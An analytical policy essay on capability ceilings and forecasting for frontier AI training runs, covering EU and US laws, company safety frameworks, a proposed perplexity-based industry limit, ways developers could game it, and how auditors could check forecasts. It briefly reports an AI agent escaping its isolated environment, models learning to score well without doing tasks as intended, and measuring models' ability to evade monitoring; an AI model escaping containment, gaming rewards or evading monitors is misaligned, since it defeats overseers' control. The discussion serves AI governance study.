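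The comparison with brakes fits an industry better than a single run, because a developer can halt a run almost immediately. After the halt, the company's staff and its competitors will keep improving their methods, which can make the saved model more capable. A margin that covers only the forecast error doesn't allow for these later gains.

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little, and that a halt in AI development is unlikely to last extremely long. This is an argument for one of the lowest rows in the table, or for a row below them.

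Others consider a false alarm much more harmful. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause would probably turn into a long slump because recent progress depends on investors' momentum, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He cites the benefits of AI, above all in medicine, and the danger that authoritarian states build it first. He also expects AI systems to be among the best defenses against misused ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed.

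These arguments are mainly about pausing the whole field, and stopping one run has far smaller downsides. They become relevant to a ceiling if every company has to keep the same wide margin below it for years, because that has much the same effect as lowering the ceiling.

Anthropic's recent models illustrate what a wide margin would rule out. Suppose the company's internal index had a ceiling of 180, and Anthropic had forecast its models' scores exactly but with a stated standard error of 4. A 5% rule would have allowed Claude Fable 5 (169.9) and blocked Claude Opus 5.5 (177.4) and Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4), although neither blocked model crosses the ceiling. The rule would have kept two safe and useful models from the public if the danger really begins at 180, but it is harder to call those losses needless if nobody knows where it begins.

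A developer can get closer to the ceiling by taking smaller steps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies which increase capability in small, planned increments usually face fewer unexpected jumps. Suppose the standard error is 40% of the planned gain (an invented figure) and the developer's best model scores 168. Under a 5% rule, it can aim for 175.2 with its next model. If that model scores as forecast, the following one can aim for 178.1. This brings the developer close to the ceiling, but it has twice taken a 5% risk of exceeding it, for a total risk of almost 10%. It has also trained one more large model that someone could steal and develop further.

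## What developers, laws and proposals currently require

None of the main laws and company policies on advanced AI requires a developer to predict, before a training run, how capable the finished model will be. The European Union comes closest, with rules that call for an estimate of compute before a large run. Companies that sign its code of practice also estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. American state laws and company policies rely mostly on tests of models that already exist.

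### Laws that call for a prediction

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them, under its July 2025 guidelines, to estimate training compute before a large pretraining run begins.

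This forecast is made before training, but it covers only compute, which the developer largely chooses and which is a poor guide to ability. At the average rate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can match a model trained two years earlier with eight times as much compute. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but if it does so before the model exists, it has to rely on a forecast of ability.

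Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk, partly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also leave a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that understate a model's ability.

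This estimate covers the whole company rather than a particular run. Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching the next tier within a year at 30% and plans three large runs in that time. Each run might have a chance of about 11%, or the first two might have 1% each and the third 29%. The company needs the figure for each run to keep to a ceiling. The Code also sets no procedure for comparing past estimates with what happened.

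California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations the developer intends to use and operations used for later reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They must also summarize their risk assessment when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require them to predict the abilities of a model before they train it.

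The threshold also misses some very capable models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so they aren't frontier models under the statute as enacted, however well they score.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Neither law requires a capability forecast.

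### Thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They then test their models for those capabilities. They use forecasts mainly to decide how often to test and how much room to leave below a threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early warning evaluations. The company sets an alert threshold far enough below each critical capability level that a model should trigger the alert in one round of testing before it can reach the level by the next. Setting the threshold requires predicting how much a model can improve between rounds. The framework doesn't commit the company to publishing this prediction.

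The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains something close to a ceiling. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. But the rule applies to capabilities a model already has. The framework doesn't require a forecast before training that could stop the run from starting, so OpenAI could follow the rule and still train a model that exceeds the ceiling.

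Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Under the old policy, a credible forecast that a training run would cross a threshold gave the company a reason to prepare safeguards or plan for a pause, because it would have to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company now weighs such a forecast alongside other considerations.

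Nine months later, Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run, from November to January. Amodei wrote in an essay that the next generation of models requires a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So a company can pause before a run without a rule requiring it to. It can also resume on its own judgment, and outsiders have no forecast to check that decision against.

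### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of November 22 is the most discussed attempt to limit the models themselves. It is based on the view that surprising new abilities come mainly from predicting text better. If so, pretraining loss can serve as a shared measure of general intelligence, no matter how much of the research AI does by itself.

In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes basing the common limits on perplexity "and other measurements". The first limit would apply until developers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He also wants shared norms for attacking safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe.

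Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gives neither a level nor a starting date for the first limit. OpenAI staff told early critics that the essay wasn't yet a specific proposal.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. It gives one number per model, and Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, but a model that predicts text well can usually still improve a little. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for limits, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute threshold doesn't capture those efficiency gains.

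Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning turns the base model into a capable agent, and they can follow it throughout pretraining. A limit on loss therefore needs less forecasting than any other capability ceiling. The developer can start the run and stop when the loss gets too close to the limit. It only has to predict how much the loss will fall when it lowers the learning rate at the end. If that drop is 0.02 and the limit is 0.70, the developer has to start lowering the learning rate while the loss is at least 0.72.

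Setting a limit to prevent models from gaining a dangerous ability would still require forecasting the loss at which that ability appears, which nobody can yet do.

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself names four weaknesses: the figures are hard to compare between companies, they don't connect to tests that people can act on, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

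### Comparing companies by their loss

If one company's tokens average four characters and another's average three, losses of 0.72 and 0.54 per token, respectively, both equal 0.18 per character. A limit of 0.70 per token would permit the first company's model and forbid the second's, although they predict text equally well. OpenAI staff answered that developers can easily adjust for this, and the conversion is indeed simple. Davidmanheim agrees that they can, but thinks a good-faith effort to reach a common rule shouldn't leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

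The choice of text is harder to correct for. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everyone. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a company that knew it could leave similar material out of its training data, which would raise its measured loss and keep that loss above the limit.

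Mowshowitz cares less at first about comparing losses between companies, because the most useful information is how the loss changes from one model to the next within a company. A rule could likewise allow each company a fixed drop from the loss of its current best model, so no one would have to compare tokenizers. But the leading company would keep its lead for as long as the rule lasted, so its competitors might refuse to sign.

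### Making a model look weaker than it is

A limit on loss would reverse companies' usual incentive to make their models look good. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that it is surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A company could probably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the test text contained a Z, the model would give it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity would be infinite.

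Anyone would notice that trick, but a mild version could be enough. Suppose a model gives 1% of the tokens in the test text a tenth of the probability it could have. This raises its loss by 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of 0.713 and satisfy a minimum of 0.70. If those tokens come from material that customers rarely need, such as an obscure file format, the company gives up almost nothing.

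A model with lower loss can also be less accurate without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because a more confident model needs a large enough rise in accuracy to make up for its confidence. For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its average loss is 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to the total. A limit based on loss would therefore rank the second model as weaker, even though it is more accurate.

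The best protection is an auditor with internal access to the company. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and datasets, then briefly train the model further to reveal any ability the company has hidden. In the mild example above, a little training on the neglected tokens should bring the loss back to about 0.69. Some cases would remain disputed, because a company could have honest technical reasons for switching to predicting several tokens at once or adopting an unusual tokenizer.

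Larsen and colleagues still expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and the industry to amend the standard over time. Davidmanheim agrees with Stein-Perlman that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considers a pretrained model's loss harder to game than most other plausible measures. That seems right, at least compared with a benchmark, which a company can fail on purpose just by training the finished model to give some wrong answers.

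### What companies would do under a limit

A limit on loss does not restrict post-training. Open models with equal loss have kept improving about half as fast as the best open models overall, and a company that could no longer lower its loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this a drawback for safety as well as for the measurement, because preliminary evidence suggests that progress through reinforcement learning is riskier. The concern is plausible, since a model trained this way can learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended, but there is too little evidence to say how much the shift would increase the risk.

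Larsen and colleagues answer that this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. A first standard could be extended to later stages of training. It would do harm only if governments and companies treated the limit on loss as sufficient and stopped working on anything broader. Larsen and colleagues consider that risk less likely to matter than the benefit of having a standard.

Research would also continue under a limit, and companies could find better training methods on small models without using them in a large one. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. A thief or a leak could give the methods to someone who hasn't signed the agreement, and a company that left it could catch up very fast.

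The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.078 every six months since early 2026. If its research kept that pace while a limit held its models at 0.70 for six months, OpenAI could then train a model with a loss of about 0.62. It would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and nobody would have tested a model in between. The jump would probably be smaller, since companies learn a lot from training large models and couldn't train them under the limit.

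Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They consider this a decisive objection only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time does good. Developers could also lift the limit in small steps. Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also restricted research on better pretraining methods. They conclude that the current version would be good, but less good than other proposals.

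Kaplan's alternative, according to oaoage, is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to the same source, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. A company would struggle to hide progress on all these measures at once by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The combination is much less convenient than loss, however, because the developer can measure overall capability only after post-training. It would again need the long chain of predictions from small runs to a finished system. Researchers have tested their forecasting methods mainly on loss and benchmark scores, and have much less evidence for predicting, before a run, how well the model will evade a monitor.

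### Limits relative to human ability

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two broader principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

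In their essay, Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

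That judgment is harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its isolated environment. Still, a developer couldn't use the two principles to decide whether to go ahead with a planned training run. Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far a model exceeds people, because people are poor at guessing the next token even in text they understand perfectly. Lower perplexity shows that one model predicts text better than another, but not how well either does science compared with a scientist.

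In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman says that the companies agreed in the White House accord on super intelligence to establish standards and best practices, and that talks about perplexity could help. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed the accord in September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Its auditors could in principle examine capability forecasts, but the reported commitments don't set a capability ceiling or require companies to make forecasts.

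### Rules that need no capability forecast

Stein-Perlman rejects limits on capability as a way to slow AI, however capability is measured. He thinks methods will keep accumulating under such a limit, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. He would rather cap the compute companies may use to improve AI or, failing that, make them wait before using a new model.

A compute cap doesn't require predicting ability, since an inspector can count chips and operations. It also slows research, because companies need compute to test new methods. The hard part is deciding which activities count toward the cap. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to evade it. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds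 up AI, and they largely ignore activities that use little compute.

The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to models. The small training runs used to forecast capabilities would be hard to classify under their definition, because a developer uses the same runs to improve its training recipe.

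A cap of this kind limits only the speed of progress, so a company that stays under it will still eventually reach any given level of capability. People will still want to know when that will happen.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Amodei had earlier called for 60 days.

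The rule is easy to follow because Anthropic can test whether the finished model advances the frontier. But the delay is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the truly dangerous level. Six delays of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six of 60 days almost a year. Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

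### What an outsider would need in order to check a forecast

If a developer claims that its next model will stay under a ceiling, outsiders currently have little way to tell whether the claim is sound. To check it, they would need to see the forecast before training begins, the small training runs it was based on, and the result.

The developer would have to give an auditor the forecast, the planned compute and post-training, the version of the index and the conditions of the final test. A company that wants to keep this information secret could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file containing it. Nobody can work out a detailed file from its hash, but once the company reveals the file, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed.

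With hashes alone, a company could lodge five different forecasts for the same run and later reveal only the one that came true. The auditor therefore has to allow only one forecast per run and know about every run, which requires records of how the company uses its chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

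The auditor would need the size, training length, random seed, loss and test scores of every small run, including those that went badly. If the company left out a few small models that did unusually well, the curve would predict a weaker large model. With the full set, the auditor can refit the curve in minutes and test it on the largest small run. The auditor can also try other formulas that fit about as well but predict different losses for large models, as the two versions of the Chinchilla constants do. The auditor could also repeat one small run, chosen at random. If the loss differed by more than a change of seed could explain, the data would be suspect.

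Companies guard this information because a competitor could learn from it how efficient a new recipe is. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. A forecast audit could work on similar terms. The auditor would keep the curves secret and publish only a comparison, for instance that the developer forecast a score of 172 with a standard error of 4, while the auditor's fit gave 175 with a standard error of 5.

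Someone would have to be inside the company to do this work. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists such evaluators, with access like an employee's, among the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. Access won't settle every dispute, as METR found at Anthropic. But a forecast filed in advance is easier to judge than a general claim about the pace of research, because it can be checked against the finished model's score.

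To compare forecasts across runs, the auditor can calculate

z = (measured score − forecast score) / stated standard error.

If the forecasts are sound, the values of z average about zero and have a standard deviation of about 1. An average well above zero means that the company keeps underestimating its models. With nine independent runs, an average above 0.67 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If the stated standard error is 4 index points, an average of 0.67 means the forecasts are typically 2.7 points too low. A company's forecasts could also be right on average but have intervals that are too narrow. If the intervals were accurate, three or more of ten models would score above the upper end of their 90% intervals only about 1% of the time.

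A company could try to protect its forecasting record by stating very wide margins of error. Under a rule that limits the chance of crossing a ceiling, wider margins would lower the highest forecast with which it may start a run. Margins that are too narrow would let it train larger models until their scores showed that the margins were wrong.

Nine large runs could take a company several years. The auditor could get a record sooner by also requiring forecasts for medium-sized runs, which developers do far more often, and scoring them the same way.
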